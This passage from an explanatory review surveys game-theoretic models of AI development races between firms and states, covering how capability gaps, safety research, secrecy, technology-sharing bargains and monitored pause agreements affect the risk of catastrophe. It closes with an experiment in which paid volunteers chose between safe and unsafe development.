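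AI safety research might encourage companies to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes active work on lowering the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. A lower tax could make deployment more attractive. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have refrained from fielding, partly for fear of mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability might persuade them to field these weapons while serious risks remain.

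It is less clear how often this would raise total risk rather than waste some of the benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and others, in which competition can wipe out the benefit of a safety breakthrough. A net increase in risk requires restrictive assumptions, and the group considers it highly unlikely in practice. The race with knowledge levels probably makes the effect look larger because a leader there can only jump from a 5% risk per attempt to the full δ0, with nothing in between.

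More safety work can lower the chance of survival even without rivals or sudden jumps. *Notes on risk compensation* analyses a single AI laboratory that chooses how far to push capabilities. The effect can occur if the laboratory prefers going without AI to a catastrophe and the value it places on extra capability has no upper limit. The paper gives the example of aeroplanes, which would crash less often in total if they were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, because nobody would fly.

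Flying also shows why the effect can end. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from riskier flying. If extra capability eventually stops being worth much, more safety work first lowers the chance of survival and later raises it. The bottom two rows of the table show the same recovery, for the simpler reason that the states have no more powerful version to deploy.

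Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a safety advance until it is large enough to do more good than harm, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states prefer it. The example gives mixed support to the second idea. With δ0 at 0.18, cutting the risk of partial deployment from 5% to 2.5% leads tied states to switch to the weaker version, and total risk falls from 9% to 4%. With δ0 at 0.22, the same improvement leads a leader that had been waiting to deploy instead, and total risk rises slightly, from 3.7% to 4.0%.

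### Changing the rules of the race

Stafford and colleagues test whether their results hold under three changes. In one version, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Their example is American aviation accidents during the Second World War, which killed more than 15,000 people in the United States as its military rushed to adopt new aircraft. In this version, the leader no longer needs to worry about being harmed by the laggard's disaster, but both still want to win. A gap can still be riskier than a tie, and making the technology safer can still raise total risk.

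Another version makes full deployment at level 3 as risky as at levels 1 and 2, instead of perfectly safe. States then have less reason to wait, because no amount of learning makes their best technology safe. In this version, a large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity is high and weak technology works fairly well. When enmity is low or weak technology works poorly, the large gap is the safest of the three. The danger therefore does not always peak at a middling gap, even in a model with more than one size of gap.

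With three racers, safety also depends on how many are in front. A single leader with two laggards is safest when enmity or the performance of weak technology is low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, the safest race can have two leaders and one laggard.

### How much weight the model can bear

The November 2022 paper is a draft labeled "preliminary", and Fudenberg and Koh still cited it as a working paper in September 2026. Its formal results also cover only particular parameter ranges. Stafford and colleagues extend them with numerical calculations, which suggest that a tie is at least as safe as a gap for a wide range of other values once enmity and the performance of weak technology are high enough.

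Reporting only the lowest-risk equilibrium makes some races look safer than they may be. In the risk-compensation example with δ0 at 0.18, the 9% risk depends on each state expecting the other to hold back in the gap. In another equilibrium, both deploy fully and the disaster risk is 19%. Stafford and colleagues find that the difference between the best and worst equilibria is largest when the temptation to cut corners is moderate. States that distrust each other might well end up in the worse one.

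The pace of progress is also fixed, so a state cannot spend more to learn faster. Research costs nothing, so no laggard drops out to save money. If competing were expensive enough, a state might deploy a risky technology just to end the race. Stafford and colleagues think this would be rare, since governments can usually put their money into other sources of power.

The most important assumption behind the frustrated laggard is that its technology works equally well whatever its rival knows. Apart from the order in which the states act, a level-1 attempt has the same chance of success against a state at level 2 as against one at level 1. A real leader might use its better technology to defend itself, as a state with advanced cyber defences could against a crude cyberweapon. The laggard's chance of winning would then shrink as the gap widened, and it might give up. Stafford and colleagues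 expect that in such a race, which would be closer to Hörner's race without a finish line, racers would cut the most corners when the laggard is close to quitting.

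## Whether the leader waits for safety research to catch up

In the race with knowledge levels, a state learns to use a technology safely only by becoming more advanced itself. But safety can also improve without any advance in capabilities, as researchers find better ways to test and control existing systems, so a leader may gain by waiting.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The heads of some rival companies soon backed him, as Murphy reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written later the same month, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. The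 answer depends partly on the capability gap between the firms.

### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A racing firm gains one unit of capability per period, and development costs nothing. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed, g, which is below 1, so a racing firm's capability grows faster than the threshold. A firm is pacing if it moves at speed g, keeping level with safety research.

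Two distances describe the state of the race:

- D is the leader's capability minus the safety threshold, or how far the leader has gone beyond what is safe.
- G is the capability gap.

If both firms race, D grows by 1 − g per period and G stays the same. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, D shrinks by g per period and G shrinks by 1.

The hazard rate is positive only when D is above zero. It may rise with D, but it doesn't depend on the laggard's capability or speed. A leader that pauses while D is above zero remains dangerous until safety research catches up.

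A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm that gains 0.1 units of capability earns 22% more, and its rival earns 10% less. If both gain 0.1 units, each earns 11% more. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh leave out all other harm and note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about losses to society.

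### When firms race and when they pace

Fudenberg and Koh compare two possible Markov perfect equilibria. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard races until it catches up, while the leader chooses the best moment to stop and wait. Once the firms are level, they pause until safety research catches up and then pace together, unless they are so far above the threshold that waiting isn't worthwhile.

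Suppose the hazard rate has the same value, λ, at every distance above the threshold. Two cutoffs then determine which equilibria exist:

- Pacing is an equilibrium if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).
- Racing is an equilibrium if λ is at most (1 − g)α.

The cutoffs come from what a firm gives up by pacing. It gains 1 − g fewer units of capability per period than it would by racing. If its rival also paces, the firm's profit growth rate falls by (1 − g)(α − β). If the rival keeps racing, the rate falls by (1 − g)α, because the rival's slowdown no longer offsets part of the loss. In both cases the firm avoids a hazard of λ.

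With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table gives the value of each path, as a multiple of current profit rate, to two firms that start level on the safety threshold. It uses a discount rate of 3 per period, which affects the values but not the cutoffs.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing |
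| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing |

When the hazard rate is 0.3, level firms cannot sustain pacing, because either would do better by racing, whatever the other did. If they race, the chance of disaster is 26% in the first period and approaches certainty as the race continues. When the hazard rate is 1.2 and the firms pace, they face no risk. The more dangerous technology leads to the safer race, for much the same reason that a safety improvement could increase total risk in the race with knowledge levels.

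Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm gives up less by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard rate of 0.3, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at 0.9.

At a hazard rate of 0.9 with the original g, each firm would rather pace than race, but only if its rival will pace too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper on the same problem, describes a January 2026 public conversation that fits this case. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

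Whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects the laggard to do after catching up. Suppose the leader is on the safety threshold with a gap of 0.1. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 times its current profit rate. Pacing until the laggard catches up requires the same sacrifice whatever happens next, but it is worth 0.370 if both firms then pace and only 0.340 if both then race.

### Why a wider gap makes the leader race

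Even in the pacing equilibrium, a leader may decide that waiting would take too long. If it paces along the safety threshold while the laggard races, the laggard catches up after G/(1 − g) periods. With the same numbers as before, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the leader these values:

- waiting: 1/3 + (1/15) × exp(−6G)
- racing forever: 1/(2 + λ)

The value of waiting is the 1/3 the leader would get by pacing forever against a laggard that raced but never caught up, plus the extra benefit of both firms pacing once they are level. A wider gap delays that extra benefit and so lowers its present value.

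| Capability gap | Periods until the laggard catches up | Value of waiting | Lowest hazard rate at which the leader waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.370 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.353 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.344 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.337 | 0.97 |

The last column rises from the lower cutoff toward the upper cutoff as the gap widens. When the laggard is far behind, the leader is effectively slowing down alone, so it needs a much stronger reason to do so.

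When the hazard rate is 0.9, the leader waits only if the gap is below about 0.29. At a gap of 0.2, the leader waits, the laggard catches up, and no disaster ever happens. At a gap of 0.3, both firms race forever, so the chance of disaster is 59% in the first period and disaster is eventually certain.

Fudenberg and Koh prove a more general version of this result that also covers leaders above the threshold and hazard rates that rise with D. At any given distance from safety, widening the gap can make a leader race when it would otherwise have stopped, but never the reverse.

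This is the opposite of the Armstrong model's result, where a nearby laggard makes the leader less careful. Here the leader is willing to let a nearby laggard catch up, because the two will soon slow down together. The laggard's speed even helps, since it shortens the wait. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this gives the laggard one reason to race, because the leader would be less willing to wait for it if it slowed down.

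The gap does not always affect whether the leader races or paces. In the racing equilibrium, the leader races at every gap. If the hazard rate is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the safety threshold paces however far behind the laggard is.

### What the leader loses by waiting

This result depends heavily on the profit function, in which an extra unit of capability always raises the leader's profits by the same percentage, even if the leader is already far ahead. In many markets, a firm that already has most of the customers has less to gain from improving its product.

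Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* allows the leader to wait for safety research to catch up, but in its leading example safety research makes no progress. In that example, two firms divide a prize, and the more advanced firm gets the larger share. A firm that stops can never restart, and the hazard exists only while someone is developing the technology. If one firm has stopped, the other should continue only while the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard rate.

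For instance, suppose that each extra unit of capability multiplies a firm's share relative to its rival's by 2.718, and that the hazard rate is 0.15 at the leader's current level and rises as it advances. The growth rate of the leader's profits then equals the rival's share. If the rival stopped 1 unit behind, its share is 27%, which exceeds the hazard rate, so the leader continues. If the rival stopped 2 units behind, its share is only 12%, so the leader stops too. A wide gap now makes the leader more careful because it has little market share left to win.

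The gap can have the opposite effect if the race is for a single prize. In the pacing model, the leader's profits fall as soon as the laggard begins to catch up. In a race to deploy first, the leader earns nothing from its lead until the end, so it can use most of that lead for safety work and still win.

Tan's model of pre-emption is a race of this kind in which time improves safety. The chance that deployment is safe after t years of research is 1 − exp(−kt), where k is the speed of learning. Suppose k is 0.2, deployment costs 10, the prize is worth 30 and a disaster costs each state 100. The payoffs then imply these times:

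| Condition for deploying | Earliest time | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying first is better than letting an equally safe rival do so | 2.0 years | 67% |
| Deployment has a positive expected payoff for the state that does it | 9.4 years | 15% |
| Deployment has a positive expected payoff for both states combined | 12.2 years | 9% |

Evenly matched states deploy after two years. Tan argues that a leader could ignore the pressure to go first if reliable monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time. With these numbers, a leader whose rival would need ten years could wait until deployment was worthwhile even without that pressure.

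The same monitoring could also alarm the laggard. Tan expects a laggard that sees its rival nearing deployment to rush out an unsafe system before it loses. A lead would then encourage patience early in the race but rushed deployment near the end. These predictions are informal, however, because the two states in Tan's formal model are equal and their payoffs don't depend on the size of the gap.

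### Leaders already far beyond the safety threshold

A leader exactly on the safety threshold can keep advancing without risk at speed g, the rate at which the threshold rises. A leader a distance D above the threshold can wait only by stopping completely, and the wait lasts D/g periods. During the wait, the hazard continues, the leader makes no progress, and a racing laggard gains on it. If D is large enough, the benefit of becoming safe is too far off to justify stopping.

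In the example with g at 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the widest gap at which the leader stops:

| Distance above safety, D | Widest gap, hazard rate 0.9 | Widest gap, hazard rate 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | Any gap |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 0.08 | Never stops | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | Never stops | Never stops |

A short delay can therefore rule out a pause. At a hazard rate of 0.9 and a gap of 0.2, a leader on the threshold is willing to pace. If it raced for 0.04 periods, perhaps because it misjudged what was safe, it would be 0.02 above the threshold and would no longer be willing to stop. Even two firms with no gap between them keep racing once they are more than about 0.06 above the threshold.

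Firms stop when they are slightly unsafe and continue when they are very unsafe because, with a constant hazard rate, going further does not make the next month any more dangerous, but it does make returning to safety take longer. Fudenberg and Koh also allow the hazard to rise with D, but not at an increasing rate. If each further step added more danger than the last, a leader far above the threshold might have a stronger reason to stop, and their proof would not rule this out.

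With a constant hazard rate, a leader that is going to stop should stop immediately. If the hazard rate rises with D, the leader may prefer to race for a while first. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard rate is 4.8 × D and safety research moves at 90% of full speed. From a particular starting point above the threshold, the leader's best plan is to race briefly and then pause. The laggard catches up during the pause, and both firms wait for safety research to reach them.

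Racing first lets the leader keep its lead for longer and start the pause with higher profits. It also brings a period of greater danger and a longer wait, but both are modest in this example because racing increases D by only 0.1 per period. An observer who saw the leader speed up might wrongly conclude that it did not intend to stop.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far each firm has been able to see the other's capability and respond immediately. But AI companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, L. A model becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk only L periods after its firm develops it.

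Suppose two firms are level and both are pacing, and each will race forever once it sees that the other has sped up. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L during the lag L before its rival can react. From then on both race, so the rival never closes the gap, and the cheater earns higher profits until a disaster occurs. A longer lag therefore increases the reward for cheating.

With g at 0.5 and the same payoffs as before, firms can sustain pacing up to these lags:

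| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 periods |
| 0.9 | 0.61 periods |
| 1.2 | Any lag |

At a hazard rate of 1.2, cheating is not worthwhile even if the rival never finds out, because the danger outweighs the profits from any lead. At 0.6, even a short delay before the rival finds out is enough to prevent pacing. Secrecy therefore matters most when the technology is moderately dangerous. A racer can use secrecy to create a gap in this model, whereas in the one-shot models secrecy mattered because racers did not know the gap when they made their only choice.

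Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from showing their internal progress to outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR. This would let a rival react sooner and reduce the reward for cheating. But their calculation assumes a model is harmless until deployment. If an internal model can cause a disaster, any delay in revealing it also hides an existing danger. This is a practical concern, since in May 2026 METR published an assessment of risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

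A delay in seeing a rival stop can be as damaging as a delay in seeing it speed up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm learns the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the average delay is long, a firm that stops first may lose a lot of ground before its rival follows. There can then be an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. If the average delay is short, both firms eventually stop, although each would rather stop second.

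If a firm suspects that its rival might never stop, faster detection can discourage it from stopping first, because it loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. If both firms wait, neither stops first. For firms with a middling level of trust, an improvement in detection can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both stop early, but a larger improvement restores it.

### When the laggard is dangerous too

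The pacing equilibrium depends on the assumption that only the leader creates a hazard. The laggard can race at full speed without endangering anyone until it takes the lead, and by then it has a reason to slow down. A leader on the safety threshold can therefore make the whole race safe by itself while it leads. It could not do this in the race with knowledge levels, where an ill-informed laggard can cause a disaster while still behind.

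The earlier example assumed that the laggard adds no risk while it is catching up. Suppose instead that it adds a hazard of 0.2 per period, and both firms otherwise behave as before. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard needs 0.4 periods to catch up, so the wait carries an 8% risk of disaster instead of none. The risk rises with the gap, because a wider gap takes longer to close.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a race in which every laboratory's technology adds to the danger. Three equal laboratories advance from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that is better than human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. At full speed, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting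 group, and does not present them as estimates of the real risk.

If one laboratory almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three almost stop, it falls to 6%. One laboratory's restraint reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would, because its rivals remain dangerous.

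In Gan's model, laboratories race because finishing early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize. A laboratory that finishes a year before two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three finish together. If every laboratory immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But the model leaves out leads that rivals can observe and react to during the race, so it does not show whether a leader would slow down more or less as its lead grew.

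*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about two countries, does start with a gap of six months. The laggard also creates a hazard once it reaches the level at which AI automates machine-learning engineering. The laggard learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

The leader in this race can wait longer than its six-month lead suggests. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a laggard six months behind would catch up in six months if the leader stopped. Gan's laggard takes 12 months, because about 80% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. If its own research advances at speed a and it closes a share δ of the gap each month by copying, a leader that stops with a gap of G stays ahead for

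(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

(This formula treats the laggard's own research speed as constant, whereas Gan's calibration lets it accelerate.)

A pause by the leader alone can still greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe in this model. The chance is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months and 27% if both do. These figures assume that the danger ends in both countries as soon as either one finishes, for example because the winner can protect everyone. Without that assumption, slowing the leader looks much less useful, since the laggard still has to go through the dangerous part of development. Even a 24-month pause by both countries then leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 7% if the danger ends for everyone when the first country finishes.

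The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on risk can make the leader safer but raise the risk for the world. Such a ceiling slows the leader mostly towards the end, when AI is most capable, which lets the less careful laggard catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period avoid this.

The same lead also gives the leader less time as a pause goes on. Both countries' stocks of computing power keep growing during the pause, so a laggard that secretly resumed would advance faster than before. It would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

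## Why some agreements need a gap of middling size

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down without making a deal. Rivals can also bargain over restraint, with each giving something up. A bargain lasts only while both sides prefer it to racing, and a change in the gap that makes the bargain better for one side can make it worse for the other.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain like the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries with nuclear weapons offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the countries without weapons keep this promise and passes on technical knowledge. In the model, the leader shares some of its AI discoveries and the laggard stops its own research.

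### The terms of the deal

In each period, two states decide whether to do research, which costs 1. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. Each discovery that goes beyond what either state knows has a probability θ of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI, and a state that is behind has to catch up before it can reach it first.

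An ordinary discovery is worth α in every later period. A state that has it alone gets all of α, and if both states have it, each gets half. Once one state reaches transformative AI, it gains τ in every later period and its rival loses κ. Research also causes an accident with probability φ, and both states then lose λ. An accident doesn't end the race, unlike the disasters in most of the earlier models.

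Under the deal, each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The laggard does no research and gives up its chance of reaching transformative AI first. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. A Markov strategy could not include this punishment, which depends on what a state did in the past.

The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without doing research, and the leader is certain to win. Both also suffer fewer accidents, since only the leader does research and it shares only technology it has already tested.

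### When the gap is too small or too large

Stafford and Trager give a numerical case in which the deal works at only one gap. A payoff in the next period is worth 95% of the same payoff now (δ = 0.95). The other values are ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4, and each state's research causes an expected accident loss of 0.25 per period (λφ). The model's payoffs imply these gains from keeping to the deal, measured in periods of research spending:

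| Capability gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 | Laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | Deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | Leader stops sharing |
| 4 | 12% | 7.8 | −1.2 | Leader stops sharing |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give it up. As the gap widens, that chance shrinks and free technology looks better.

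The leader decides just after making a discovery. Sharing an older discovery halves what the leader earns from it, and at every gap this is a loss of 0.45 per period, or 8.55 in present value. Avoiding a race is worth 11.7 to the leader at a gap of 1, 9.3 at a gap of 2 and 8.1 at a gap of 3, where it is less than the loss from sharing.

A deal to share technology therefore fails at wide gaps because the leader leaves it. In the one-shot game of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the laggard breaks a mutual pause once the gap is wide enough. The leader in that game doesn't have to share its technology, so it has less reason to leave.

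The result also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. With the other values unchanged, the same equations give these outcomes:

| Value of an ordinary discovery, α | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | A laggard far enough behind quits, even without a deal |
| 0.4 | A deal can hold at any gap of 2 or more |
| 0.6 | A deal can hold at gaps of 2 to 5 |
| 0.9 | A deal can hold only at a gap of 2 |
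| 1.2 | No deal can hold |

The top two rows show what Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect, in which a wide enough gap prevents a race. When α is below about 0.33, a distant laggard loses more from research than it gains from its discoveries, so it gives up. Between 0.33 and 0.5, the laggard would keep doing research, but the leader is willing to share at any gap to avoid the accidents that research would cause.

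When α is above 0.5, a leader that is far enough ahead would rather put up with the accidents than share its discoveries. A deal then needs a gap in a middle range, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. When α is 1.2, the laggard still needs a gap of at least 2 to accept, but the leader will share only at a gap of 1, so no deal is possible.

### Why higher stakes can help

In this model, a more painful loss can make a deal possible, whereas in most of the earlier models it makes the race more dangerous. If κ is 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept a deal even at a gap of 1, but the leader has so little to fear from losing that it never shares. Raising κ makes the leader willing to share at wider gaps, and Stafford and Trager find that if the stakes are high enough, there is a gap at which both sides accept.

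Higher stakes also make the laggard less willing to give up the race, so the range of workable gaps moves outward:

| Cost of losing, κ | Gaps at which a deal can hold |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 16 | 4 and 5 |

Two states with a gap of 2 could therefore make a deal when κ is 4 but lose it when κ rises to 8, because the laggard would then rather race. Raising the stakes helps the states reach a deal only when the leader is the one reluctant to agree.

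The exact ranges deserve little weight. The paper is a July 2022 draft marked "Preliminary", and Stafford and Trager establish the conditions for a middle range partly by numerical calculation. The model also allows gaps only in whole steps, which can produce odd results. If κ is 3, for example, the laggard refuses at a gap of 1 and the leader narrowly refuses at a gap of 2, so there is no deal, even though one is possible when κ is 2 or 4. Stafford and Trager suspect that if gaps could be any size, the laggard might always refuse when it is close enough behind.

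The model also fixes the risk of an accident. A state can avoid causing accidents only by stopping its research, not by working more carefully. The model therefore leaves out the danger that Stafford and colleagues study, in which a laggard deploys technology it doesn't yet understand. A deal might also reduce that danger by taking pressure off both sides, but this model cannot show by how much.

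### Why cash can fail where knowledge works

A leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. If it paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and start racing again. Regular payments avoid this problem, but the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard makes none, so the gap widens. In the numerical case, the leader would make nine ordinary discoveries, on average, before reaching transformative AI. Each one makes a race less threatening to the leader and so lowers the most it would pay to prevent one.

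If a laggard that is far enough behind would drop out anyway, the leader will eventually stop paying it. The laggard can foresee this and has a reason to start racing shortly before the payments end, while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier. The deal can unravel in this way back to the start.

Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard's threat to race stays as strong as it was at the start. Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off, sharing works where cash fails. When discoveries are slow, the gap can widen slowly enough for regular payments to work. In some cases cash works and sharing does not.

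The laggard could also compensate the leader. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a treaty between unequal rivals and argues that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join. If it wouldn't, the laggard could offer concessions. In the numerical case, a gap of 3 leaves the leader only 0.5 short of accepting, while the laggard gains 5.8, so a fairly small concession might be enough to get the leader to join.

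### Hidden research and the nuclear precedent

So far, each side can see whether the other is keeping its promise. Stafford and Trager also let the laggard do research in secret. It cannot use these discoveries openly, and an accident would reveal the secret research. For some parameter values the laggard cheats, so the leader never agrees to share. But if transformative AI is many periods away, or accidents are likely or damaging, the laggard may prefer to accept the free technology and save the money it would have spent on research.

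In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over discoveries one at a time on a fixed schedule. A deal is still possible for some parameter values, but bad luck can end it. If the leader finds nothing for a long time, it may run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of the middle-gap effect. In 1958, American intelligence judged several countries capable of building nuclear weapons within a decade. They were close enough to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough behind to accept help with nuclear energy instead of building weapons. The American and Soviet draft became a treaty only after the superpowers added promises to share civilian technology. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them.

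The case fits the model only loosely. The leaders already had the bomb, so the other countries were not giving up a chance to be first, and American security guarantees also persuaded some of them. Some studies find that civilian assistance makes a country more likely to pursue weapons. This risk comes from the same knowledge that keeps the laggard's threat credible. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the same treaty as an example of a large gap, so the history doesn't show that a middling gap was necessary.

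The laggard may find its side of the bargain harder to accept when the technology is AI. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. Stafford and Trager's deal leaves the laggard in that position.

### How long a pause can last

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a deal in which both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Either country could secretly start improving its AI again, so the other must find out and respond in time. In Gan's main example, the time available is how long the lagging country would need to catch up with the paused leader.

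Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly resumes racing gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and starts racing again. A 32% chance of getting caught in time is enough to deter it, because its expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than pausing.

Less time to respond means that inspectors have to work more intensively to reach that 32%. Agreeing to pause is worth 1.5 to each country before monitoring costs, so neither will pay more than that. Because growing computing power shortens the laggard's catch-up time, monitoring becomes more expensive as the pause goes on:

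| Months into the pause | Months the laggard needs to catch up | Monitoring cost per country | Can the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The deal stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring keeps the deal worthwhile for 31.8 months, while doubling it means the deal is never worthwhile. If the laggard also commits to matching the leader's safety research, the deal can last 25.5 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which is longer than any of these periods.

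These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a laggard that secretly resumes at the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes first after it restarts. The laggard's cheating would therefore not be decisive if only finishing first mattered.

A small gap makes this kind of deal difficult because it leaves little time to respond. If the laggard cannot copy the leader and has equal computing power, it must be at least 11.6 months behind for a deal to work even at the start. The minimum gap falls to 7.3 months if the laggard has half the leader's computing power, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes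 that the incentive to sign may be sensitive to the gap.

A wide gap gives the countries more time, but it may also weaken the laggard's reason to cooperate. In Gan's main example, each country gets half the strategic control if they race and both survive. If the leader would get 55% instead, the laggard gains less from a safe pause and more from a successful breakout, and the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it falls to month 2.9. Gan points out that a wider lead could have both effects, but the model doesn't link the size of the lead to the division of control, so it doesn't show whether a middling gap would be best.

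Greater danger can also undermine the deal. In the main example, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. When Gan uses the 80% risk from the simulated race instead, a leader that caught the laggard cheating at the start would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. The laggard knows this, so monitoring cannot deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring price, the deal can hold only from then until month 10.4.

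## How people ahead and behind behave in experiments and tournaments

The models assume that racers work out the best response to every gap, which real people may not do. Researchers have tested parts of the theory on paid volunteers, athletes and fund managers. A disaster in most of the race models harms everyone, but in these tests a player whose gamble fails does not ruin the rival as well, which is a weakness common to all of them.

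### An experiment framed as an AI race

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closest to the situation in the models. The researchers recruited people online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

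The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Choosing Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no risk of a setback, and a winner's setback did not reduce the loser's earnings.

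The task is based on an evolutionary model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Simulated developers in this model tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more, rather than calculate their best response. A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then repeat its rival's last move. Unsafe developers work s times as fast but suffer a personal setback with probability p.

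If the final prize is much larger than anything earned along the way, developers are better off all being safe when

p > 1 − 1/s,

because unsafe developers would reach the prize s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Safe behaviour spreads, however, only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

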